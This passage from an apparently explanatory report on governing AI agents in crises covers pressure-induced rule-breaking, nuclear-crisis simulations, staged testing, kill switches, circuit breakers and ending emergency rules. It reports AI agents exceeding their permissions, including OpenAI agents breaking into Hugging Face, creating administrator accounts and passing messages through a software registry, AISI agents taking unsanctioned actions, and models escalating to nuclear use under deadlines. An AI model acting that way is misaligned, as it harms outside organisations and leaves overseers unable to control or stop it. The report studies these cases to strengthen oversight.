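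| Remedy | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.468 | 0.545 |
| Repeating the rules | 0.409 | Not reported | 0.511 |
| Checking its own plan | 0.334 | Not reported | 0.529 |
| Pressure isolation | 0.354 | 0.558 | 0.561 |

The fourth remedy, a separate program that checked each plan before the agent carried it out, improved results by only 3.2 percent in preliminary tests. Pressure isolation clearly helped Gemini but made little difference to GPT-4o, and repeating the rules worked better for Qwen. No remedy returned any of the three models to its low-pressure score. The results therefore support enforcing permissions outside the model, as the broker for cloud systems does, even if the company also uses other remedies.

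Another drawback of isolation is that it can hide a real deadline from the agent during a crisis. If an intruder will reach the next machine in two minutes, an agent that does not know this could choose a plan that takes ten. The company could give the agent the deadline as a number, without the pleading.

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, later expressed the idea as a formula:

P = σ(M × W / r)

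W is the work the agent still has to do, r is the time or number of steps it has left, M is at least 1 and grows with the user's urgency, and σ represents how sensitive the model is. If the agent needs 10 more steps, W / r is 0.5 when 20 remain and 5 when only two remain. In the paper's model of the agent's choice, the agent breaks a rule when:

P × (f₁ − f₂) > λ

Here f₁ is the agent's estimate of its chance of failing if it follows the rule, f₂ is its estimate if it breaks the rule, and λ is a fixed penalty for breaking it. The formulas are meant as a way of thinking, not for calculation, and the results reported with them match those of the earlier paper, so they are not new evidence. The formulas suggest a simple remedy. If an agent can complete its task by reporting that no permitted action will work, following the rules no longer means failing, and f₁ falls.

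### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to total nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

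Nine games had no stated deadline, and GPT-5.2 was very restrained in them. It lost all four that it played against the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline. In the games with a deadline, it won six of eight against the others and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. It reached total nuclear war twice, but both times an accident in the simulation turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. Only Gemini chose total war deliberately, in one game. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, but no model chose any of them.

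These games can show that restraint in one setting does not guarantee restraint in another. Anyone testing a model for use in emergencies should therefore vary the deadline as well as the subject. The games are much weaker evidence that the deadline itself caused the change, because the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the more likely explanation.

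The games also cannot show how often a deployed system would escalate. The models were playing characters, including one that the instructions described as unpredictable, and nobody suffers from a nuclear strike in a game. A deployed system would have different instructions and tools, and probably a person reading its advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence the options a leader sees than to choose one.

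Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested something closer to that role. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend one of several actions in 151 scenarios. They varied the countries and wording, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

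Some versions of each scenario added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5.2's increase was 4.2 points, which is small compared with how much its behaviour changed in Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because a model has many chances to escalate during a game. But even a 2 percent chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 20 percent of games that lasted 11 turns, the average length with a deadline. Playing against an opponent, with a losing position and a final turn, seems to lead to behaviour that doesn't appear in answers to single questions.

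The benchmark's most useful result for testers is that models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A company that runs a crisis scenario only once therefore learns little about what its agents will do the next time.

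### How people perform

The people who must approve an agent's actions or take over from it need testing too. Long periods of watching make them less alert. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published a study prompted by radar operators missing signals. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported whenever it made a double jump. They missed roughly 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

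People also vary widely in how long they need to take over. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017, 26 drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. An average would hide the slowest responses, which are the most likely to cause a crash. A plan that relies on a person taking over should therefore allow enough time for nearly everyone to do so.

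Neither experiment reproduces the stress of a real attack. People who respond slowly when calm may respond faster when the danger is obvious, but they may also make worse decisions, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have done.

The company can measure both speed and accuracy in a drill. It could start one without warning late in a shift, send its three reviewers 300 requests an hour, and include 20 harmful ones that they should reject. The drill would provide realistic values for p, the chance that a human decision comes too late, and h, the chance that a timely one is wrong. Twenty harmful requests would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, since reviewers who caught all of them could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

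The drill should use the same screens and agents as a real attack. Angelidis and colleagues point out that people can check only what they see, so approving a long chain of work without seeing the evidence for it becomes rubber-stamping. An agent that writes an elaborate justification for breaking a rule may also persuade a tired reviewer, and testing the agent and the reviewer separately would not reveal this.

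### From benchmark to supervised use

Angelidis and colleagues propose five stages of testing for agents that map disasters from satellite images. An agent gains autonomy only by meeting the condition at the end of each stage, and it loses autonomy if it later fails. The company could adapt the stages for its own agents:

| Stage | Satellite mapping | Condition for moving on | Equivalent for the company |
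|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Repeated test tasks, including some that are impossible | Consistently correct answers; the agent declines impossible tasks often enough | Invented attacks on a copy of the network, including some false alarms |
| Replay | Past emergencies, using only the images available then | Results close enough to the maps that analysts delivered | Records of past attacks, compared with what the security team did |
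| Shadow | Live emergencies, but nobody outside receives the results | Agreement with analysts across different types of event | Agents propose actions during an attack while engineers work independently |
| Supervised use | Results go through normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period | Agents act once a reviewer approves |
| Conditional autonomy | The agent handles low-risk parts alone | Loses this permission if its performance drifts | Agents disconnect laptops without asking |

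The emergency service that uses the agent sets the exact thresholds. The scheme is still a proposal. Angelidis and colleagues found no published replay or shadow study of a satellite-mapping agent, and no agent had formally passed even the first stage. They judge that current evidence supports using these agents only as assistants.

Consistency in the first stage means more than a high average. If an agent gets c of n runs right, the estimated chance that k runs would all be right is:

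C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Even if an agent is right in nine runs out of ten, the chance that five runs picked at random from those ten are all correct is only C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 126 / 252, or 50 percent, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

The impossible tasks matter because a wrong map presented with confidence can send rescuers to the wrong place. On one benchmark, the model that did best on solvable tasks rejected only 17 percent of the impossible ones, while a less accurate model, o4-mini, rejected 90 percent. Letting agents try again did not solve the problem on another benchmark. Two rounds of self-correction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct answers from 40 to 64.5 percent because it mostly stopped leaving questions unanswered, but about 28 percent of the answers it gave were still wrong, as before.

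Replay suits satellite mapping better than cybersecurity. A flood follows the same course whatever map the agent draws, so analysts can compare the agent's map with the original. An intruder would react if an agent disconnected a machine, and the old logs don't record that reaction. The security team's original decisions may also have been wrong, which makes them an unreliable standard for judging the agent's. The company can use replay to test how well its agents recognise an attack, but it needs a live opponent to test their response.

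The shadow stage is also slow for rare events. With two attacks a year, the company would need five years to observe ten. Drills can provide more cases. Under the expected-loss rule, agents should decide whether to cut off a branch office only if their error rate is below 13.4 percent. If they make no mistakes in 21 independent drill decisions, the company can be 95 percent confident that they meet this standard, because an agent with an error rate of 13.4 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of making none. If they make one mistake, the company needs 34 decisions for the same confidence.

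The test is strict. An agent with a true error rate of 10 percent is good enough for this function but would get through 21 decisions without a mistake only 11 percent of the time. More drills would make it easier to recognise such an agent. Until then, the company can leave the decision with its reviewers and let the agents act only when nobody answers.

Passing a test is evidence only about one version of a model, with particular tools, instructions and reviewers, in attacks that resemble the drills. A new version of the model needs a new test, and a renamed tool might too. Twenty-one successful decisions by single agents are also weak evidence of how 200 agents would behave when acting at once. Because a crisis is partly defined by conditions that nobody has tested, an agent that passes every stage still needs limits on what it can do.

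### Live drills

In October 2025, two months before the San Francisco blackout, legal scholars including Matthew Wansley of the Cardozo School of Law proposed requiring robotaxi companies to take part in emergency simulations. They argued that officials should not wait for a real emergency to find out whether companies can meet their obligations (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The simulations would cover different types of emergency and include companies that provide automated driving for private cars.

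A city and a robotaxi company could run a blackout drill without stopping traffic. Software could simulate hundreds of cars asking for confirmation at dark junctions, while the company's real remote staff answered them and city dispatchers called its hotline. Officials could require the company to answer dispatchers within 30 seconds throughout the drill, as California now does, and to keep the cars' waiting times below a set limit. Such a drill would probably have exposed Waymo's backlog of requests before it blocked a street. The company would need to repeat the drill as its fleet grows, because a team that can handle 800 cars may not cope with 4,000.

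Officials should choose the scenario and time of each drill. A company that chose its own would tend to rehearse the emergencies it had prepared for, with extra staff on duty. Officials should also vary what fails. A drill that floods the remote staff with requests depends on a working mobile network, so officials could run a separate drill on a closed course, where they cut the connection and check where the cars stop.

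The company with 200 agents could hire security specialists to attack a copy of its network several times a year. Some drills should disable parts the crisis plan depends on, such as the program that checks permissions or the security manager's account. Others should be false alarms, to find out whether staff can recognise one and how much damage the crisis rules do in the meantime. Neither the agents nor the reviewers should know in advance which attacks are drills.

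Using a copy of the network limits the harm from a mistake only if the agents cannot escape the copy. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so before starting a drill, a company needs a reliable way to stop its agents.

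## Halting or containing the AI when it is part of the emergency

A company that suspects its own agents can restrain them in four main ways, from mildest to most severe: slow them down, limit them to reversible actions, isolate them or switch them off. Under each, it loses some of the agents' work, which someone or something else then has to do.

| Measure | What the company loses | What must take over |
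|---|---|---|
| Slow down: fewer actions per minute, or a short pause | Speed | People do the urgent jobs; the rest wait |
| Reversible actions only | Deletions, payments and other final steps | People take each final step themselves |
| Isolate: cut network connections and credentials, but keep the machines intact | Everything the agents do for anyone else | Staff, simple scripts or a separate backup system |
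| Switch off: end the agents' processes and lock away the models | All the agents' work, and perhaps evidence held in memory | The same, probably for longer |

Slowing agents down limits harm that builds up over many actions, but does not prevent a single disastrous one. A rule that allows agents only reversible actions has to cover sending data out as well as deleting it, because nobody can take back a leaked file. Isolating the agents preserves the evidence that investigators need. Switching them off may not stop work they have already passed to other programs.

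The right measure depends partly on how likely it is that the agents are at fault. Let q be that probability, H the harm they would do if nobody intervened, C the cost of a measure, and b the share of the harm it prevents. Then:

expected loss = C + q × (1 − b) × H

Suppose H is 1,000 for the hypothetical company with 200 agents, and the other figures are as follows:

| Measure | C | b | Loss if q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
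|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 20 | 100 | 500 | 900 |
| Slow down | 5 | 30% | **19** | 75 | 355 | 635 |
| Reversible only | 20 | 80% | 24 | **40** | 120 | 200 |
| Isolate | 60 | 95% | 61 | 65 | **85** | 105 |
| Switch off | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

With these invented figures, each measure is best at some level of suspicion. If the agents are also defending the network against a cyberattack, isolating them might cost 240 and switching them off 400. Limiting them to reversible actions would then be the best choice even at 90 percent suspicion, because they could go on disconnecting infected machines. But an intruder who controls the agents could do a lot of damage with reversible actions. If the limit prevented only 40 percent of the harm, the expected loss would be 560, compared with 285 for isolation.

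### Safe states

Stopping an AI system is safe only if its inaction does no harm. An AI developer that stops a test loses some computing time. Garmin Autoland, however, cannot stop safely until it has landed the aircraft, and a robotaxi that stops in the street may block a fire engine.

Some of the company's agents, such as those that answer questions from staff, could safely stop at any time. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database could leave both copies incomplete. The company can create safe states by dividing long jobs into steps that each leave the network working. When ordered to stop, the agent finishes or reverses its current step. An agent under suspicion should not get that extra time, so a separate program should reverse the step.

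Stopping the AI also requires people who can do its work. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, recommends that operators practise essential functions without the AI, so that they never become too dependent on it to withdraw its authority. The company could run its network without agents for one morning every few months. If its staff could not cope, the last two measures in the table would not work in practice.

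### The five-second pause of 2010

Financial exchanges have the most experience of stopping fast automated systems. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One firm's automated program was trying to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, while prices were falling rapidly.

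In testimony for the exchange operator CME Group, Duffy (2010) said that the contract's price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second. This set off an automatic five-second pause at 2:45:28 p.m., during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trades took place. The pause is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Each sale lowers the price and can set off more.

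Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the recovery, and slides from the regulators, SEC and CFTC (2010), also date the rebound from it. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though one event cannot prove that it caused the recovery. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably worked mainly by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

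The pause did not stop the selling program, which continued until 2:51, by then into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At about 2:45, a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares. About 14 percent of securities fell more than 10 percent below their 2:40 prices, and some traded at one penny, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges' rule for halting the whole market required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which had dropped about 9 percent. The 10 percent trigger also stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., so even a slightly larger fall would not have halted trading.

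### Market-wide halts

US exchanges have since changed the rule. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Unlike the five-second pause, these halts give people time to read the news, talk to one another and reconsider their orders.

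The 7 percent threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Start of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges, a brokerage regulator, and advisers from large financial firms, concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Prices swung less after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the threshold. In *The dark side of stock market circuit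 breakers*, Vereckey quotes him as saying that the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts".

The halts also reached some markets late. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, but staff at CME had to halt its futures manually after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. The options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began. An AI operator often can't undo late actions in this way, such as when the AI has sent an email or deleted data.

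Thresholds also go out of date. The first version of the rule, from 1988, set its thresholds in points on the Dow, and the lower one, 250 points, then equalled a 12 percent fall. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the index had risen so far that this was a fall of only 4.5 percent. On 27 October the market reached that threshold and was halted for half an hour, then reached the second threshold, a fall of about 7 percent, and closed for the day. Staff at the securities regulator found little evidence of trading problems that would have justified a halt. Exchanges have used percentages since 1998. The company should likewise set its limits as shares of its network or of normal activity, since disconnecting 50 laptops could be disastrous for a small firm but routine for a large one.

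In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent move. Prices fell through both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the rule on 8 January. The 5 percent threshold was low for China, where share prices normally move more than in the United States. The second threshold was only two percentage points away, so when trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who feared being unable to sell until the next day had a reason to sell at once.

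### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A rule that halts trading when prices fall to a threshold can make a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a model market, one with a halt rule and one without. In the version with the rule, investors accept lower prices as the threshold gets closer, because they do not want to hold shares they may soon be unable to sell. These lower prices make a halt more likely. The paper also examines trading in E-mini contracts from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicts, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased when the market neared a threshold.

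The model isolates the effect of the rule, but the trading data cannot do so as cleanly, because markets mostly approach a 7 percent fall on terrible news, which would cause heavy selling anyway. Other research on March 2020 suggests the opposite effect. WFE, the exchanges' own trade association, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. Exchanges have an interest in defending their halts, but the finding comes from detailed records of trades and quotes. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster towards the threshold, but also cited the New York Stock Exchange's observation that the market settled near 7 percent on three of the four days.

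The MWCB Working Group found no support for a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It noted that on 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent without reaching 7, and that on the other days prices kept falling after the halt. The second argument is weak because the next threshold after a 7 percent halt was six percentage points away, so a magnet effect was unlikely for most of the day. The index came close to a 13 percent fall only on 16 March.

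Research on China is also divided. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. On balance, a magnet effect seems likely when a threshold is close to ordinary price movements and the halt is long, but the evidence for one at the current American thresholds is mixed.

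AI agents might rush to act before a halt, even though they have no savings to protect. In tests, some models broke more rules as a deadline approached, and a warning that the agents will stop in ten minutes creates a deadline. Staff who rely on the agents might also hurry to submit their own jobs. Exchanges have to publish their thresholds to be fair to investors, but the company does not have to announce a countdown, and an immediate stop leaves nobody time to rush.

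Chen also suggests looking for direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly, rather than relying on prices alone. The same approach is useful for AI. The company's agents may be busy because there is a lot to do, so evidence that they are ignoring corrections or using credentials they should not have would be a better reason to stop them than high activity.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

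When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had the power to stop them. The main delay was in recognising that it needed to. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to an evaluation; they advise that stopping it is not necessary |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI takes the compromised software registry offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
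| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that every workload using the main model's family has stopped |
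| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same family |

Hugging Face, the organisation under attack, contained the agents before their operator, OpenAI, knew about the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's team had cut off their network access. OpenAI detected the activity eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended.

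The decision on 27 June was the clearest missed opportunity to pause the test. Staff had already linked the suspicious activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the registry as a message board. Pausing would have done little harm. If it had done 1 unit of harm and could have prevented 1,000, it would have been worthwhile at any chance of success above one in 1,000. Staff could therefore have justified a pause without knowing how serious the outcome would be.

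Containment took several steps. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the evaluations and blocked them from starting again. It also disabled 311 parts of the registry that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Ending the agents' processes alone would have left those accounts in place. On 23 July staff reported that everything had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found a version that was still running. Staff may have missed it because it had little traffic.

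OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious monitor alerts is false. These alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt all work of a given type across the company, and that can end an evaluation if nobody responds to the page. The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof in the right place for a test, because the staff on 27 June would have had to show that the activity was harmless.

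OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after learning what to look for, and the staff who saw the June alert let the evaluation continue. Outside reviewers have not settled the matter. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the June decision and the response after 19 July. War on the Rocks also notes that OpenAI supplied much of the data.

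### The AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later that month but stopped it faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

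On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. It later worked with GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to remove what the agents had left there.

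The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so the agents had up to three days before the alert. Containing them in a minute instead of an hour would have made little difference, but an alert on the first day could have prevented most of the activity. AISI acknowledges that its monitoring was not designed to watch the evaluation in real time. It is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions immediately, and limiting internet access during these tests to reduce what an agent can do before anyone notices.

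AISI's task was easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because AISI had to stop one evaluation on machines it could identify, while OpenAI had to trace a family of models through a large research network. An operator that wants to stop its agents within an hour therefore needs an up-to-date list of where they are running.

### What a working stop needs

Some regulators have started to ask for stop controls. India's central bank proposed in June 2026 that financial firms should be able to override, suspend or deactivate their models, including through a kill switch, according to Hindustan Times. But such controls can fail. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another agent, working for the system through a separate service, keeps changing the shipments.

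To work, a shutdown has to stop every process that acts on the agents' behalf. The trading program that ran until 2:51 and the model version that OpenAI found on 29 July both show how easily a shutdown can miss one. At the hypothetical company, raising the number that cancels old approvals would stop agents from using permissions they already have. The company would also have to stop the service that signs new approvals, cancel scheduled jobs and close any accounts the agents had created.

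The agents also must not be able to alter the order to stop. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to parts of its research systems, and they might be able to cancel an order sent through a system they administer. The company should therefore send the order through separate accounts and machines. It should also be able to cut the agents' network connection using equipment they cannot log into.

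The company should then use independent records to confirm that the agents have stopped, because neither the agents' own reports nor an acknowledgement of the order is enough. It could check firewall, server and database logs for any changes the agents made after the stop. If those logs are missing, the company does not know whether the stop worked. Eurasia Review argues that in such cases the operator should reduce the agents' permissions in proportion to the risk, rather than carry on because nobody can prove that anything is wrong.

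Finally, the stop has to work in the time available:

time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver the order + time to confirm it < time until serious harm

Suppose a fault makes the agents disconnect 220 healthy laptops an hour, and the company can keep working with up to 55 disconnected. It has 15 minutes to stop them. If it takes six minutes to detect the fault, five to decide, one to deliver the stop command and two to confirm that it worked, the company finishes with a minute to spare. If a manager instead takes 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the agents will disconnect 110 laptops during the decision alone. OpenAI's limit suits evaluations but would be far too long here.

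The company could solve this by combining two lessons from the exchanges. An automatic pause after 20 disconnections would take effect within seconds, without anyone having to judge the cause. People could then decide whether to isolate the agents or let them continue. In drills, the company should record the slowest stop as well as the average, because one slow stop is enough to cause the harm.

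### False alarms and misuse

A stop control creates new risks. The market closure of October 1997 followed the rules exactly but was a mistake, and trading halts also lock out investors who have good reasons to sell. The danger is greater when somebody triggers the stop deliberately. A button that switches off 200 agents during a cyberattack would be one of the most valuable things on the network to an intruder. It is sensible to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page, but the same default for the company's agents would let an intruder disable them by blocking the staff's phones.

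This is a good reason to limit the control, but not to go without it. The company could let any member of its security staff pause the agents for ten minutes, but require two people to isolate or switch off all 200. If nobody confirmed or cancelled the pause in time, the agents would resume with permission for reversible actions only. The company could also stop agents in groups, so that a mistake or a stolen password would not disable all of them. Involving a second person takes time, but the pause provides some. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who classify losses of control partly by how hard they are to interrupt, recommend emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, so the second person must be easy to reach.

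A restriction can also block the people responding to an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish the defenders from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

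Hugging Face does not treat this as an argument against safety measures, but advises defenders to test a capable model of their own before an incident. The company with 200 agents would need to take the same precaution in case it had to stop all its agents. If they all use one supplier's model, a fault in that model could force the company to switch off its attackers' tools and its own defences together. A small group of agents that use a different model, with separate credentials and permission only to read logs, could keep helping investigators while the others are off.

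## Ending the crisis state and restoring routine rules

The end of a crisis is harder to recognise than the start, partly because crisis rules can make a network look calm. At the hypothetical company with 200 agents, the crisis rules let agents disconnect infected machines without asking, so during an attack only 60 of the 300 requests an hour reach the three reviewers and the queue stays short. If a manager mistook the short queue for the end of the attack and restored the routine rules, the reviewers would receive all 300 requests an hour. The company should therefore count every action that would need approval under routine rules, including those the agents take without asking.

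### Exit thresholds

Suppose a crisis begins when this count rises above 90 an hour, the most the reviewers can clear. If the crisis also ended as soon as the count fell below 90, small fluctuations would switch the rules back and forth. An exit threshold of 60 leaves a margin, and it has a practical meaning, because two reviewers could handle 60 requests if the third fell ill. The company could also require the count to stay below 60 for two hours:

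| Time | Count per hour | One threshold, at 90 | Exit after two hours below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 95 | Crisis | Crisis |
| 2:30 | 85 | Routine | Crisis |
| 3:00 | 100 | Crisis | Crisis |
| 3:30 | 80 | Routine | Crisis |
| 4:00 | 92 | Crisis | Crisis |
| 4:30 | 70 | Routine | Crisis |
| 5:00 | 55 | Routine | Crisis; the two hours begin |
| 7:00 | 45 | Routine | Recovery begins |

With a single threshold, the rules change five times in two and a half hours. If each change cancels unused approvals, reviewers have to repeat their work, and staff may lose track of which rules apply. The drawback of a margin between the entry and exit thresholds is that crisis rules last until 7:00 instead of 4:30. An even lower exit threshold could keep them in force for days. For example, the count averages 40 on a quiet day, so with an exit threshold of 40, ordinary variation would keep restarting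 the two-hour period.

An intruder who knows that recovery can begin after two quiet hours can wait, so two quiet hours do not prove that the intruder has gone. Before recovery begins, the security staff should also find out how the intruder got in and close that route.

Sahoo uses the same Control Quality Score thresholds to impose and lift restrictions, with no minimum period. Below 0.6, drones may take only reversible actions and their irreversibility budgets are frozen. If the score moved between 0.59 and 0.61, these limits would switch on and off repeatedly. If drones had to hold a score of 0.7 for 15 minutes before the limits lifted, those in Sahoo's example would have stayed restricted until minute 48 instead of minute 33. That delay seems reasonable, since one of them had just partly ignored an order.

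### Restoring functions in stages

When the crisis state ends, some rules tighten and others loosen. Agents again need approval to disconnect a machine, but they can install updates without approval. The company should generally restore the stricter rules first, because restricting agents unnecessarily usually does less harm than leaving them with too much freedom.

| Stage | Change | Condition for the next stage |
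|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents need approval to disconnect machines, except those that staff have just reconnected | Reviewers keep up without extra help |
| 2 | Staff reconnect machines in groups | No sign of the intruder for a day after the last group |
| 3 | Agents install updates without approval | Investigators have copied the evidence that updates could erase |
| 4 | Agents may ask to try new configurations or delete old backups | None; routine rules apply in full |

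The exception in the first stage lets agents act quickly if a reconnected machine is infected. Suppose the company disconnected 400 machines and eight still carry the intruder's software. A first group of 20 has only a 34 percent chance of including at least one of the eight, so a day without trouble after reconnecting that group is weak evidence that the remaining machines are clean. Once 100 machines are reconnected, the chance is 90 percent. The company should start with machines that hold nothing valuable and reconnect the payment system last.

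Ending the crisis state does not automatically revoke the access that people granted during it. An engineer may have opened a firewall port, given an outside investigator a password or let a colleague use the approval queue. If there are 60 such grants and staff have a 98 percent chance of remembering to cancel each one, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one remains. An intruder could use a forgotten password months later.

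The company should list each grant of emergency access when someone makes it, with the name of its owner and an expiry time. Before the crisis state ends, a person outside the response team should cancel every grant on the list. That person should also compare the live accounts and permissions with a copy from before the attack, to find any grants that people forgot to list in their hurry.

### Automatic expiry and human approval

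A crisis rule can end when its time runs out or when a person decides to end it. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which agents with different owners work together under rules recorded on a blockchain. In this design, software freezes suspect work automatically, but only people can set the thresholds for a freeze. The company could add a rule that frozen work resumes only after a person authorises it.

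Requiring a person to approve the restart suits work that can wait. A system that restarted itself as soon as the fault cleared might repeat the failure before anyone understood it. However, the system stays stopped if that person is asleep, and requiring approval does not guarantee a careful decision.

Extra freedoms should expire by default. If nobody acts, the agents lose their permission to disconnect machines without asking, and the company returns to rules it has tested. Restrictions should stay in force until someone lifts them, so agents would remain barred from deleting backups. If the permission to disconnect machines expired during an attack, the queue of approval requests would return, so the software should warn staff an hour beforehand and let them renew the permission.

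### How emergency rules become permanent

Renewing emergency powers can become a habit. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended the state of emergency six times. It ended in November 2017, after parliament had written several emergency powers into ordinary law. According to *Permanent Emergency*, these included powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to force religious establishments to close. In Britain, deaths in the Northern Ireland conflict had fallen sharply by 1977, but the Global Campus of Human Rights notes that emergency measures stayed in force until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

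Lawmakers often respond to this risk with sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless they renew it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) point out that these clauses also make controversial laws easier to pass, because critics expect another chance to object. Researchers have rarely studied sunset clauses seriously, so the evidence that they work is thin.

The same thing could happen at the company without anyone intending it. Once agents disconnect laptops on their own, managers give the reviewers other work. To restore approval, the company then has to find staff again, and the few mistakes this would avoid are hard to see.

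### Ackerman's escalating majorities

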